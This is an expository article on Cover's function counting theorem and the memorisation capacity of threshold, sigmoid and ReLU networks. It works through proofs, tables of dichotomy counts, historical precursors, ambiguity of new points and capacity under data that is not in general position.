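# Cover's counting theorem, the capacity of threshold and sigmoid networks, and why the classical bounds do not carry over to ReLU networks

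## What it means for a network to fit N labelled points

The capacity of a neural network is the number of labelled examples that it can reproduce without error. A network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is a search for good values of those numbers. A network can fit N labelled points if some setting of its parameters makes it return every label correctly. If it can do this whatever the labels are, a perfect fit is no evidence that the labels follow any rule. Capacity therefore bears on how much data a network needs before it can learn something from that data. It also bears on how small a network can be and still store a given set of labelled examples.

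Engineers who built adaptive circuits took up the question around 1960. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described an adjustable "neuron" and noted that it could realise only some of the truth functions of its inputs, a fraction that shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Switching theorists then worked on counting these functions. At the Stanford Research Institute, Thomas Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, derived a capacity from the count, and Cover (1965), in *Notes on Classification Capacities*, then considered networks of several units. Work on layered networks stalled for lack of a way to train them. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, recount that Widrow's own group gave up and moved to adaptive filtering. Work revived after 1985, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey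 Hinton and Ronald Williams made the backpropagation training method widely known. Eric Baum, and then Eduardo Sontag in *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, studied the same question for networks with a hidden layer. Practice has since moved to deeper networks of ReLU units, and Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, remark that the older studies offer limited insight into those.

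### Units and networks

A unit starts from a weighted sum. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ the sum is

t = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b

with weights a₁ and a₂ and a constant b, the bias. With d inputs there are d weights and still one bias. The unit then applies a fixed function to t, its activation function:

- A threshold unit (other names are perceptron, Heaviside unit and sign unit) outputs 1 if t > 0 and 0 otherwise. Some authors use +1 and −1.
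- A sigmoid unit has an output that rises smoothly between two finite limits. The usual choices are the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which runs from 0 to 1, and tanh(t), which runs from −1 to 1.
- A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, t), which is 0 for negative t and t itself otherwise.

Widrow and Hoff's neuron was a threshold unit built in hardware, with sixteen toggle switches for the inputs. It had seventeen adjustable weights, one for each switch and one for the bias, which they treated as the weight on an extra input fixed at +1.

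Sontag's theorems use a looser definition of a sigmoid than the one above. The function must have different finite limits as its input goes to plus and minus infinity, and a non-zero slope at some point. A theorem about all such sigmoids therefore does not cover threshold functions, which are flat everywhere except at the jump, or the ReLU, which grows without limit.

In a layered network the outputs of one row of units are the inputs of the next. The rows between the input and the final output are the hidden layers, and the last step is a plain weighted sum with no activation function. With one hidden layer of k units the whole formula is

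f(x) = c₀ + c₁σ(t₁) + … + cₖσ(tₖ)

where σ is the activation function and t₁ to tₖ are the weighted sums of the k units. The width w of a network is the number of units in its widest hidden layer, the depth L is the number of hidden layers, and W is the number of parameters, weights and biases together. For the formula above, each hidden unit has d + 1 parameters and the output has k + 1, which makes k(d + 2) + 1 in all, or 13 for three hidden units on points in the plane. In a deep network of constant width almost all the parameters sit between hidden layers, where each of w units has a weight for each of the w units before it, so W is roughly w²L.

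Papers define depth differently, so the depth reported for the same network can differ by one. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, count only hidden layers. The "3-layer" networks of Yun and colleagues have two hidden layers. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, include the output layer in the depth and count only non-zero weights as parameters.

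### Dichotomies of points in the plane

Suppose each of N points is labelled + or −. An assignment of labels to all N points is called a dichotomy, and there are 2^N of them. A network produces a dichotomy if its output is positive at every + point and negative at every − point. It shatters a set of points if it can produce every dichotomy of that set, using different parameters for each if necessary.

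For a single threshold unit, the border between the classes is the set of points where t = 0, which is a line in the plane, a plane in space, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. A dichotomy is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the + points on one side and all the − points on the other. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, point out that the bias can be treated as an extra weight, so separating points in d dimensions by any hyperplane is the same problem as separating points in d + 1 dimensions by a hyperplane through the origin. Cover uses d for the number of free parameters, which is three for a line in the plane, although the points have two coordinates.

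Separating points in the plane with a straight line illustrates the possible cases. A line can produce every labelling of two distinct points, because it can pass between them, with either side positive, or leave both on the same side. A line can also produce all eight dichotomies of three points that are not collinear. Two of these give all three points the same label, and in the other six one point differs from the other two, so a line can cut off that corner of the triangle. If the three points are collinear, no line can label them +, −, + in order. Along the line through the points, the weighted sum t is either constant or changes at a steady rate, so it can change sign only once, and this labelling needs two changes.

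Every set of four points in the plane has a + and − labelling that no line can separate. Sontag goes through the cases. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate the two ends of one diagonal from the two ends of the other, because it would have one whole diagonal on each side and the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, because any line with all three corners on one side has the whole triangle on that side. If three or more of the points lie on a line, no line can separate the + points from the − points when three of them are labelled +, −, + in order.

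General position excludes such accidents by requiring that no more points lie on a common hyperplane than the dimension forces. In the plane, any two points share a line, so the condition is that no three do. Widrow and Lehr note that points drawn from a smooth distribution satisfy it automatically, while points with binary coordinates often do not. For instance, each face of a cube contains four of its corners, one more than general position allows in three dimensions.

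To count the dichotomies a line can produce, suppose N points lie on a circle. A line cuts the circle into two arcs, so the + points must be consecutive. A run of one to N − 1 points can start at any of the N positions, which gives N(N − 1) dichotomies, and the two in which all labels agree bring the total to N(N − 1) + 2. A line can therefore produce 14 of the 16 dichotomies of four points, 22 of 32 for five points, and 32 of 64, or half, for six. Widrow and Lehr give the same figure for four points in the language of switching circuits, where a single threshold unit with two binary inputs realises 14 of the 16 logic functions and misses only "exclusive or" and its negation. By Cover's counting theorem, any other arrangement in general position gives the same totals as the circle.

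### Four meanings of capacity

"Can fit N points" leaves open which points and which labels. Authors have specified these in four ways, which give three different values of N for straight lines in the plane.

| Name | Which sets of N points | Which labels | Lines in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | at least one set | all | 3 |
| Sontag's middle measure | almost every set | all | 3 |
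| Memorisation capacity | every set of distinct points | all | 2 |
| Separating capacity | random points | random, with success half the time | 6 |

The VC dimension is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed the theory behind it in the Soviet Union from the late 1960s. It is the size of the largest set that the network shatters. Because one such set is enough, the VC dimension can be large even when the network cannot fit some labellings of much smaller sets. An extreme example is a single sine unit, sin(γx), whose only parameter is the frequency γ. Sontag observes that if the x-values have no rational relation to one another, some γ brings the outputs as close as one likes to any pattern of values between −1 and 1. The unit therefore shatters sets of every size, and its VC dimension is infinite. Yet no γ fits the labels +, +, −, + at the points 1, 2, 3, 4. At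 consecutive integers, each output equals 2cos γ times the previous one minus the one before that. Since sin 0 = 0, positive outputs at 1 and 2 force cos γ to be positive, and a negative output at 3 then forces a negative one at 4.

Sontag's middle measure disregards point sets that cannot be shattered only because of a coincidence in their positions. It is the largest N for which shattered sets are dense: given any N points, there are points arbitrarily close to them that the network can shatter. For lines it is 3, since an arbitrarily small shift moves three points off a common line. Density alone is a weak guarantee (the rational numbers are dense but make up almost none of the real numbers), so Sontag adds a property called robustness: a small enough shift of the points in a shattered set leaves it shattered. Networks with one hidden layer of threshold, sigmoid or ReLU units all have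 this property, and for them "dense" does mean "almost every". To show that the measure is at most N, we must find N + 1 points that the network cannot shatter even after any sufficiently small shift. Sontag later found such sets for broad classes of functions in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (1997).

Memorisation capacity is the largest N such that the network can fit any labels on every set of N distinct points. For lines it is 2, because no line can separate the middle of three collinear points from the other two. Yun and colleagues note that the definitions of VC dimension and memorisation capacity differ essentially in one quantifier, "there exists a data set" against "for all data sets". A network that fits every set of N points fits almost every set, and one that fits almost every set fits some set, so memorisation capacity is at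 most the capacity for almost every set, which is at most the VC dimension. An upper limit on the VC dimension is therefore also an upper limit on memorisation capacity, but an upper limit on memorisation capacity need not limit the VC dimension. Yang and Yang call the limits that the VC dimension puts on memorisation relatively weak because they use only the existence of a single shattered set.

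The results also differ in which labels they use and how closely the network must match them. Sontag's three measures require only the right sign at each point. Yun and colleagues allow any target value between −1 and 1 and require the network to hit it exactly, which is at least as hard as getting the signs right. Vardi and colleagues use whole-number labels from 1 to C, as do Yang and Yang, and both groups require an exact match.

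Both of those papers also restrict the points. They consider every data set within a ball of fixed size whose points are at least a distance δ apart, called the separation distance. This requirement is weaker than the one in the definition of memorisation capacity, but it excludes points that are too close together, which is a different exemption from Sontag's. For example, the middle measure exempts coincidences such as ten evenly spaced points on a line, but a network that memorises all δ-separated data must still fit them if δ is no larger than their spacing.

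Separating capacity, which is Cover's notion, also relaxes the demand on the labels. It is the number of points at which the chance of a fit is one half, when the points are drawn at random from a smooth distribution and each label is chosen by a coin toss. For lines in the plane it is six, twice the number of free parameters. This is consistent with the impossibility of shattering four points, because lines need to fit only half of the labellings of six points, not all of them. Widrow and Lehr call 6 the statistical capacity and 3 the deterministic capacity of the corresponding threshold unit. Physicists who study networks in the limit of very many weights use the term storage capacity for a closely related quantity, the number of random patterns with random labels that a network can fit per weight.

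Random data is a benchmark, and real data can be much easier or somewhat harder to fit. Reed and Marks mention two well-separated clusters, which a line can divide however many points they contain. The corners of a cube are harder to separate than points in general position. Eight points in space are again twice the number of free parameters, now four, so in general position exactly half of their 256 dichotomies, 128, are linearly separable. At the corners of a cube, where four points share each face, only 104 are linearly separable.

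## Cover's counting theorem and its proof

Cover's counting theorem extends the count for points on a circle to every arrangement in general position and to any number of dimensions.

Cover works with hyperplanes through the origin. Take N points in d-dimensional space and treat each as a vector x of d coordinates. A weight vector w, also with d coordinates, assigns each point the sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. There is no bias, so the hyperplane w·x = 0 passes through the origin. General position here means that any d of the N vectors are linearly independent: none of the d is a weighted sum of the others. (If N is smaller than d, all N must be independent.) Under that condition the number of dichotomies that such hyperplanes can separate is exactly

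C(N, d) = 2 × [binom(N − 1, 0) + binom(N − 1, 1) + … + binom(N − 1, d − 1)]

where binom(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, and equals 0 when i is larger than n.

When N is at most d, the bracket contains every non-zero binom(N − 1, i). These add up to 2^(N−1), so C(N, d) is 2^N and every dichotomy is separable. When N = d + 1, the bracket is missing only binom(N − 1, N − 1), which is 1, so C(N, d) is 2^N − 2 and exactly two dichotomies are not separable.

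The theorem involves no randomness and holds for every point set in general position. The arrangement of the points affects which dichotomies are separable but not how many. A dichotomy and its reverse, with + and − exchanged, count as two.

### The bias as an extra coordinate

The theorem also covers lines that miss the origin, because the bias acts as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, as in Widrow and Hoff's neuron. The point (x₁, x₂) becomes (1, x₁, x₂), and w is (b, a₁, a₂). The original plane then lies at height 1 above the origin of a three-dimensional space, and each line in it is its intersection with a plane through the origin. Only the horizontal plane through the origin, with a₁ = a₂ = 0, never meets the original plane. It gives all the points the same label, as does a line far from the points. Lines in the original plane and planes through the origin therefore produce the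 same dichotomies.

In the same way, m inputs and a bias give d = m + 1. If the original points are in general position, so are the lengthened vectors. If m + 1 of the lengthened vectors are linearly dependent, they lie on one hyperplane through the origin, so the original points all satisfy b + a·x = 0 for the same a and b, not both zero. The vector a cannot be zero, since b would then be zero too. The m + 1 original points therefore lie on one hyperplane in the input space, which is a line when m = 2.

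If m counts input coordinates instead of free parameters, the sum runs one term further. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that this form, 2 × [binom(N − 1, 0) + … + binom(N − 1, m)], is an upper limit for any N points in m dimensions, in general position or not.

### Adding one point

Cover's proof adds points one at a time. Suppose we add a point y to N points, with all N + 1 in general position. Any separable dichotomy of the larger set restricts to a separable dichotomy of the original N points, so we only need to determine, for each separable dichotomy of those N points, whether y can be labeled +, −, or either.

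At least one label for y always works. Some w separates the old dichotomy, and if w·y is not zero, w labels y by the sign of w·y. Both labels work exactly when some hyperplane that separates the old dichotomy passes through y. The whole count depends on this lemma, which Cover calls geometrically obvious, and both directions have short proofs.

Suppose first that a separating hyperplane passes through y, so that w·y = 0. Replacing w by w + εy, for a small enough ε > 0, makes the sum at y equal to ε(y·y), which is positive, and changes the sums at the old points too little to alter any sign. Using w − εy instead gives y the label −.

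Now suppose that both labels work, so that a weight vector u separates the old dichotomy with y on the + side, and another, v, separates it with y on the − side. The line segment from u to v consists of the weight vectors (1 − s)u + sv, with s between 0 and 1. At any old point the sums for u and v have the same sign, so the sum for every vector on the segment has that sign too, and each of these vectors separates the old dichotomy. At y the sum changes continuously from positive to negative as s goes from 0 to 1, so it is zero for some s in between, and the hyperplane for that s passes through y.

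Let M be the number of old dichotomies that have a separating hyperplane through y. Each of them extends in two ways and each of the others in one, so

C(N + 1, d) = 2M + (C(N, d) − M) = C(N, d) + M

A hyperplane passes through y exactly when its weight vector w is perpendicular to y. These weight vectors form a (d − 1)-dimensional space. The part of a point x that runs along y adds nothing to w·x, so w·x depends only on the projection of x onto that space. M is therefore the number of dichotomies of the N projected points that hyperplanes through the origin can separate in d − 1 dimensions.

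This number is C(N, d − 1) if the projected points are also in general position, and they are. If d − 1 of the projections were linearly dependent, some weighted sum of the d − 1 original vectors would be a multiple of y. Those vectors and y would then make d dependent vectors, which general position rules out. The result is the recursion

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

The step from three to four points in the plane is a good check. Lines produce all eight dichotomies of the corners of a triangle. If a fourth point y lies inside the triangle, any line through y that misses the corners has corners on both sides. When all the corners have the same label, no separating line passes through y, so y must take that label too. Each of the other six dichotomies has a separating line through y, so y can take either label and the dichotomy splits in two. If y lies outside the triangle and the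 four points form a convex quadrilateral, the two dichotomies that don't split are those in which the corner opposite y has a different label from the other two corners. Six dichotomies split in both cases, which gives 8 + 6 = 14. This six is C(3, 2), the number of dichotomies of the corners by lines through y. A line with one side marked + that makes a full turn about y passes each of the three corners twice, and each pass changes one label, so the turn produces six dichotomies.

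### From the recursion to the formula

The recursion needs two starting values. A single non-zero vector can lie on either side of a hyperplane, so C(1, d) = 2 for every d ≥ 1. When d = 0 there is no non-zero weight vector, so nothing is separable and C(N, 0) = 0. Each remaining entry in the table below is the sum of the entry above it and that entry's left-hand neighbour.

| N | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All dichotomies |
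|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 64 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 44 | 84 | 128 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 58 | 128 | 256 |

The d = 3 column gives the counts for lines in the plane. The last entry in the d = 4 column is 128, the number of the 256 dichotomies of eight points in space that a plane can separate.

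Applying the recursion repeatedly gives the closed formula. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, writes out the first rounds. Two applications give C(N, d) = C(N − 2, d) + 2C(N − 2, d − 1) + C(N − 2, d − 2), and three give the coefficients 1, 3, 3, 1. These are rows of Pascal's triangle. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains the pattern by counting paths through the table. A path from C(N, d) back to the top row takes N − 1 steps, and at each step the dimension either stays the same or falls by one. There are binom(N − 1, i) ways to choose which i steps are falls, so that many paths end at C(1, d − i). This value is 2 when i is at most d − 1, and paths that use up all d dimensions contribute nothing. Summing 2 binom(N − 1, i) over i from 0 to d − 1 gives the theorem.

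For lines in the plane the formula gives:

- N = 4: 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of 16 dichotomies
- N = 5: 2 × (1 + 4 + 6) = 22 of 32
- N = 6: 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of 64

For any N, the sum for d = 3 simplifies to N(N − 1) + 2, the expression found for points on a circle. It grows with the square of N, while the total number of dichotomies doubles with each new point. A line can produce 92 of the 1,024 dichotomies of ten points, or 9%, and 382 of about a million for twenty points. For any fixed d, the count grows roughly as the (d − 1)th power of N, so the separable share falls towards zero as N increases.

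### The same count in weight space

The proof fixes the points and considers which labels hyperplanes can give them. The same problem can be viewed in weight space, where each point x defines the hyperplane of weight vectors w with w·x = 0. Weight vectors on one side of it label x as +, and those on the other side label it as −. The hyperplanes from N points cut weight space into regions. All the weight vectors in a region give the N points the same labels, while any two regions lie on opposite sides of at least one hyperplane and so differ in at least one label. Each separable dichotomy therefore corresponds to one region, and there are C(N, d) regions. For example, *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows three lines through the origin dividing the plane into C(3, 2) = 6 sectors.

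Each step of the proof has a counterpart here. Adding a point y adds a hyperplane, and a dichotomy splits exactly when the new hyperplane cuts through its region. The N old hyperplanes meet the new one in subspaces one dimension lower, which divide it into C(N, d − 1) pieces. Each piece cuts one old region in two, so the number of regions rises by C(N, d − 1).

The case d = 3 has an independent check. Planes through the origin cut a sphere centered there in great circles, so the regions correspond to the patches into which N great circles divide the sphere. Any two great circles meet in two points, so there are N(N − 1) crossings if no three circles meet at one point. Each circle has 2(N − 1) crossings and therefore 2(N − 1) arcs, which makes 2N(N − 1) arcs in total. By Euler's formula, crossings minus arcs plus patches equals 2, so there are N(N − 1) + 2 patches.

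Crossing an arc from one patch to the next changes the label of one point. Every arc borders two patches, so the average patch has 4N(N − 1) / (N(N − 1) + 2) sides, which is 3.75 for six points and approaches 4 as N grows. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, obtain this limit as a special case of a result for any dimension. For lines in the plane, a separable dichotomy has on average only about four single-label changes that leave it separable, however many points it has.

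A third version of the count uses the outputs. As w ranges over all weight vectors, the vector of sums (w·x₁, …, w·x_N) fills a d-dimensional subspace of N-dimensional space. The signs of the coordinates divide that space into 2^N orthants, the counterparts of the four quadrants of the plane. Each orthant corresponds to one dichotomy, and the subspace passes through C(N, d) of them.

### Precursors and Cover's part

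The formula for the number of regions is much older than the threshold unit. According to Cover and Efron, Jakob Steiner proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and Ludwig Schläfli extended it to d dimensions later in the nineteenth century. They consider Steiner's planar case trivial but say the three-dimensional case already has the essential elements of the general argument.

The history in Cover's 1964 report begins with a result J. G. Wendel published in 1962, the probability that N points scattered at random on a sphere in d-space all lie in one hemisphere. Wendel had heard of the problem from the statistician L. J. Savage, who had found the answer 7/8 for four points on an ordinary sphere. The points share a hemisphere when some w makes w·x positive for all of them. Replacing a point x with −x changes the sign of w·x, which is equivalent to changing the point's label, so the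 problem amounts to counting dichotomies. For uniformly random points, all 2^N patterns of such reflections are equally likely, and exactly C(N, d) of them leave the points in one hemisphere. The probability is therefore C(N, d)/2^N, which is 14/16 for four points on an ordinary sphere. Wendel acknowledged that the proof was essentially Schläfli's, and that the geometer H. S. M. Coxeter had referred him to Schläfli's work.

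Several people had also applied the count to threshold units before Cover. They include R. D. Joseph of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, who used the orthant version; S. H. Cameron; R. O. Winder, in a Princeton dissertation; and Perkins, Whitmore and Willis, in an internal Lockheed report. Cover notes that they all proved the theorem by some variant of Schläfli's argument about regions. The problem also arose in statistics. Harding, in *The Number of Partitions of a Set of N Points*, came to it from cluster analysis and treated the two sides of a hyperplane as an unordered pair, which halves the count. Watson, in *On Partitions of N Points*, then derived Harding's result from Schläfli's by exchanging points and hyperplanes.

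Cover therefore did not discover the number C(N, d), and did not claim to. The abstract of the journal version, *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965), describes the work as a direct application of a classical theorem, extending and unifying the results of "Winder and others". The 1964 report presents the argument that adds a new point as a new proof. Unlike Schläfli's proof, it works directly with the dichotomies, and its lemma also shows when the label of an unseen point is ambiguous. Cover's larger contribution was to apply the count to curved boundaries and to derive from it a capacity of two points per weight.

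## What Cover concluded from the count: two points per weight, curved boundaries and ambiguous new points

Cover used the count to find how many randomly labelled points a threshold unit can fit. With coin-toss labels, all 2^N dichotomies are equally likely, so the chance that some hyperplane through the origin fits the labels is C(N, d)/2^N. This formula requires the points to be in general position. Cover's exact condition on their distribution is that a point has zero chance of falling on any particular hyperplane through the origin.

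Dividing the formula by 2^N gives

C(N, d)/2^N = [binom(N − 1, 0) + … + binom(N − 1, d − 1)] / 2^(N − 1)

The right-hand side is the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. When N is at most d, there are too few tosses for d heads, so the probability is 1. When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and at most d − 1 heads means fewer heads than tails. An odd number of tosses cannot end in a tie, so by symmetry the probability is exactly one half for every d.

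Cover also considered points that arrive one at a time with random labels until no hyperplane fits them all. The chance that the unit can fit N points but not N + 1 is binom(N − 1, d − 1)/2^N, which is also the chance that the dth head in fair coin tosses comes on toss N. A head takes two tosses on average, so the mean number of points the unit can fit is 2d. The median is also 2d. This result confirmed a conjecture by J. Koford and agreed with earlier experiments by Koford and Brown. Cover proposed 2d as the natural "separating capacity", or two patterns per adjustable weight. Physicists later obtained the same figure by a different method, for units with very many weights.

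### How sharp the threshold is

The number of heads in N − 1 tosses has mean (N − 1)/2 and standard deviation √(N − 1)/2, and for large N it follows a normal distribution closely. Orhan works through this approximation step by step. In terms of Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the result is

C(N, d)/2^N ≈ Φ((2d − N)/√N)

The fraction therefore depends on how far N is from 2d, measured in units of √N. The range of N over which it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 widens only in proportion to √d, so the fall becomes steeper as d grows when the fraction is plotted against points per weight, N/d.

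| d | N = 1.5d | N = 2d | N = 2.5d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 97% | 50% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.998% | 50% | 0.08% |

A unit with 1,000 weights has a capacity of 2,000 points. It can fit random labels on 1,900 points with probability 98.9%, and on 2,100 points with probability 1.5%. More generally, Cover states that for any fixed ε above zero, the probability tends to 1 at 2d(1 − ε) points and to 0 at 2d(1 + ε) points as the number of weights d grows.

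The VC dimension of the same unit is 1,000. At 1,001 points, two of the 2^1001 dichotomies become impossible, so the unit can no longer shatter the points, but it can still almost certainly fit random labels. Between d and almost 2d points, the unit cannot fit some labellings, but these are rare.

### Circles, quadrics and polynomials

The counting theorem applies to any vectors in general position, not only to the points' original coordinates. Cover maps each point x to a vector φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_d(x)), where φ₁, …, φ_d are fixed functions whose values are now usually called features. A hyperplane w·φ(x) = 0 in feature space corresponds to a surface in the original space that can be curved. Such surfaces can again separate C(N, d) dichotomies, as long as every d of the feature vectors are linearly independent, which means that no d of the points lie on one such surface.

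Circles in the plane are a simple example. The equation (x₁ − a)² + (x₂ − b)² = R² is not linear in a, b and R, but multiplying it out gives an equation of the form

w₁ + w₂x₁ + w₃x₂ + w₄(x₁² + x₂²) = 0

which is linear in its four coefficients. The features are 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁² + x₂², so d = 4 and the separating capacity is eight points. A circle has only three degrees of freedom, but the fourth coefficient is not wasted. Multiplying all four by a positive number changes nothing, while multiplying them by a negative number exchanges the + and − sides. Lines belong to the family too, as the case w₄ = 0.

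Circles can therefore produce all 16 dichotomies of four points, unless the points all lie on one circle or one line. These include separating one pair of opposite corners of a quadrilateral from the other, which no line can do. The corners of a square lie on one circle, and if the square is centred at the origin, the feature x₁² + x₂² has the same value at every corner. It then adds nothing to the constant feature, so circles produce only the 14 dichotomies that lines produce. Moving one corner slightly outwards along the diagonal lets circles produce all 16.

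For polynomial surfaces of higher degree, d is the number of coefficients, which rises quickly with the number m of input coordinates.

| Surface | d for m coordinates | Capacity, m = 2 | Capacity, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane | m + 1 | 6 | 202 |
| Sphere | m + 2 | 8 | 204 |
| Quadric (degree 2) | (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 | 12 | 10,302 |
| Cubic (degree 3) | (m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)/6 | 20 | 353,702 |

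The coin tosses can be explained with polynomials in one variable. Take N distinct points on a line and the features 1, x, x², …, x^(d−1), so that the separating functions are polynomials of degree at most d − 1. Such a polynomial has at most d − 1 roots and cannot be zero at d of the points, so the points are in general position. It also changes sign at most d − 1 times, and its roots can be placed anywhere, so the separable dichotomies are exactly the labellings that change at most d − 1 times along the line. A labelling with i changes is determined by the label of the first point and by which i of the N − 1 gaps between neighbouring points contain a change, so there are 2 binom(N − 1, i) of them. Summing over i from 0 to d − 1 gives Cover's formula. If the labels are random, each gap contains a change with probability one half, independently of the others, like a coin toss.

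Cover's theorem also has a version for surfaces that must pass through k given points. Each given point removes one dimension from the space of weights, so the count falls to C(N, d − k), again assuming no accidental linear dependence. For example, circles through one fixed point separate C(N, 3) dichotomies, the same number as unrestricted lines.

Koford pointed out that the features can serve as the inputs of an ordinary threshold unit. The standard training procedure then finds a curved separating surface in a finite number of steps, if one exists.

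These results require the surface to be linear in its adjustable parameters. A network with one hidden layer meets this condition if its hidden weights are fixed in advance. The k hidden outputs and the constant are then the features, and the capacity is 2(k + 1) if the feature vectors are in general position. If training also adjusts the hidden weights, the features change too, and the count for hyperplanes no longer applies to the whole network.

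### Threshold functions of binary inputs

A logic function of n binary inputs labels the 2^n corners of an n-dimensional cube. A threshold unit can compute the function if and only if a hyperplane separates the two classes of corners. The corners are not in general position once n is three or more, but C(2^n, n + 1) is still an upper limit on the number of such functions. A separating hyperplane still works if every corner moves slightly. Because there are finitely many separable dichotomies, small enough movements of the corners preserve all of them. These movements can be chosen to put the corners in general position, where the count is exact.

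*Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists the true numbers.

| Inputs n | All logic functions | Upper limit C(2^n, n + 1) | Threshold functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 128 | 104 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,882 | 1,882 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 412,736 | 94,572 |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 151,223,522 | 15,028,134 |

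For three inputs, the limit exceeds the true number because only 14 of the 16 labellings of each face of the cube are separable, so no threshold function can act as "exclusive or" on a face. The limit becomes looser as n grows, and at six inputs it is ten times too high. It still shows that threshold functions are a tiny minority of logic functions. With five inputs, they make up about one in 45,000.

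Cover applied the same reasoning to Boolean functions that quadrics can separate. Squares are redundant for binary inputs, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so three inputs give seven features: the constant, the three inputs and the three pairwise products. Quadrics can therefore separate at most C(8, 7) = 254 of the 256 functions, and they reach this limit because any seven of the eight feature vectors are linearly independent. The two functions they cannot separate are parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and its negation.

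### When a new point can still take either label

Cover's other question was how many labelled points it takes to determine the label of a new one. Suppose a hyperplane can separate the N training points. A new point y is ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the training labels puts y on the + side and another puts it on the − side. By the lemma in the proof of the counting theorem, this happens exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through y. There are C(N, d − 1) dichotomies of the training points with such a hyperplane. If all C(N, d) separable dichotomies are equally likely, the chance that y is ambiguous is

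C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d)

provided that y and the training points together are in general position.

For lines in the plane, d is 3, and the chance that a new point is ambiguous is 2N/(N(N − 1) + 2). With three training points, the chance is 6/8, or 75%. With six, lines can separate 32 dichotomies, and a new point is ambiguous in 12 of them, or 37.5%. The chance is 22% with ten training points and 10% with twenty.

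When d is large, the chance that a new point is ambiguous depends on the ratio β = N/d. Both counts are sums of binomial coefficients, and the sum in C(N, d) has one more term, binom(N − 1, d − 1). If β is below 2, both sums extend past the middle of the row of Pascal's triangle, where the coefficients are largest. The extra term is then negligible compared with the rest of the sum, so the chance of ambiguity tends to 1.

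If β is above 2, the sums stop before the middle and their last terms dominate. Going backwards from the last term, each coefficient is about d/(N − d) = 1/(β − 1) times the one after it. Let q stand for this ratio and T for the last term. The longer sum is then roughly the geometric series T + qT + q²T + …, and the shorter sum is the same series without its first term T, which is q times the longer one. The chance of ambiguity therefore tends to

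1/(β − 1)

At exactly β = 2 the limit is still 1, although convergence is slow. With 1,000 weights and 2,000 training points, a new point has about a 96% chance of being ambiguous. The chance falls to one half at 3,000 points and one tenth at 11,000. Cover emphasised that ambiguity remains likely well after the chance of fitting random labels is close to zero.

A hyperplane with 1,000 weights can practically never separate 3,000 randomly labelled points. If one fits 3,000 real data points, their labels very probably follow some rule, and there is no reason to expect that rule to make all separable dichotomies equally likely. Even labelling the points with a randomly chosen hyperplane would favour some dichotomies over others, because they correspond to regions of weight space that differ in size.

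Cover was explicit about this limitation. The 1964 report applies the result to random assignments of labels and leaves out two effects that help in practice: points of the same category tend to cluster, and training procedures tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between the categories. A trained unit may therefore correctly label an ambiguous point, meaning one whose label the training data do not settle. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a post on a pattern-recognition blog, objects more strongly that equally probable labellings do not occur in practice and become even less realistic as the sample grows. This is a fair objection to using Cover's probabilities as forecasts for real data, but it does not affect the count itself. The post is mistaken in extending the objection to the VC dimension, because the error bounds based on the VC dimension hold for any distribution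 of points and labels.

### Points that are not in general position

Real data often violate general position. Images of handwritten digits, for example, have hundreds of coordinates, but shifting or slightly deforming a digit changes them together, so the images may lie in a set of much lower dimension. Häberle and Bölcskei worked out what happens to Cover's results in such cases.

Their first theorem uses two measures of dependence for N vectors. The rank r is the dimension of the space that the vectors span. The Kruskal rank s is the largest number such that any s of the vectors are linearly independent. If s = r, the vectors are in general position within the space they span, and exactly C(N, s) dichotomies are separable. If s is smaller than r but not zero, the number of separable dichotomies lies strictly between C(N, s) and C(N, r). If s is zero, one of the vectors is zero and no dichotomy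 is separable.

The corners of an ordinary cube are a test case. With the bias as an extra coordinate, the eight vectors have rank 4. Any three are independent, but the four from one face are not, so s = 3. By the theorem, the number of separable dichotomies is between C(8, 3) = 58 and C(8, 4) = 128, and the true number is 104.

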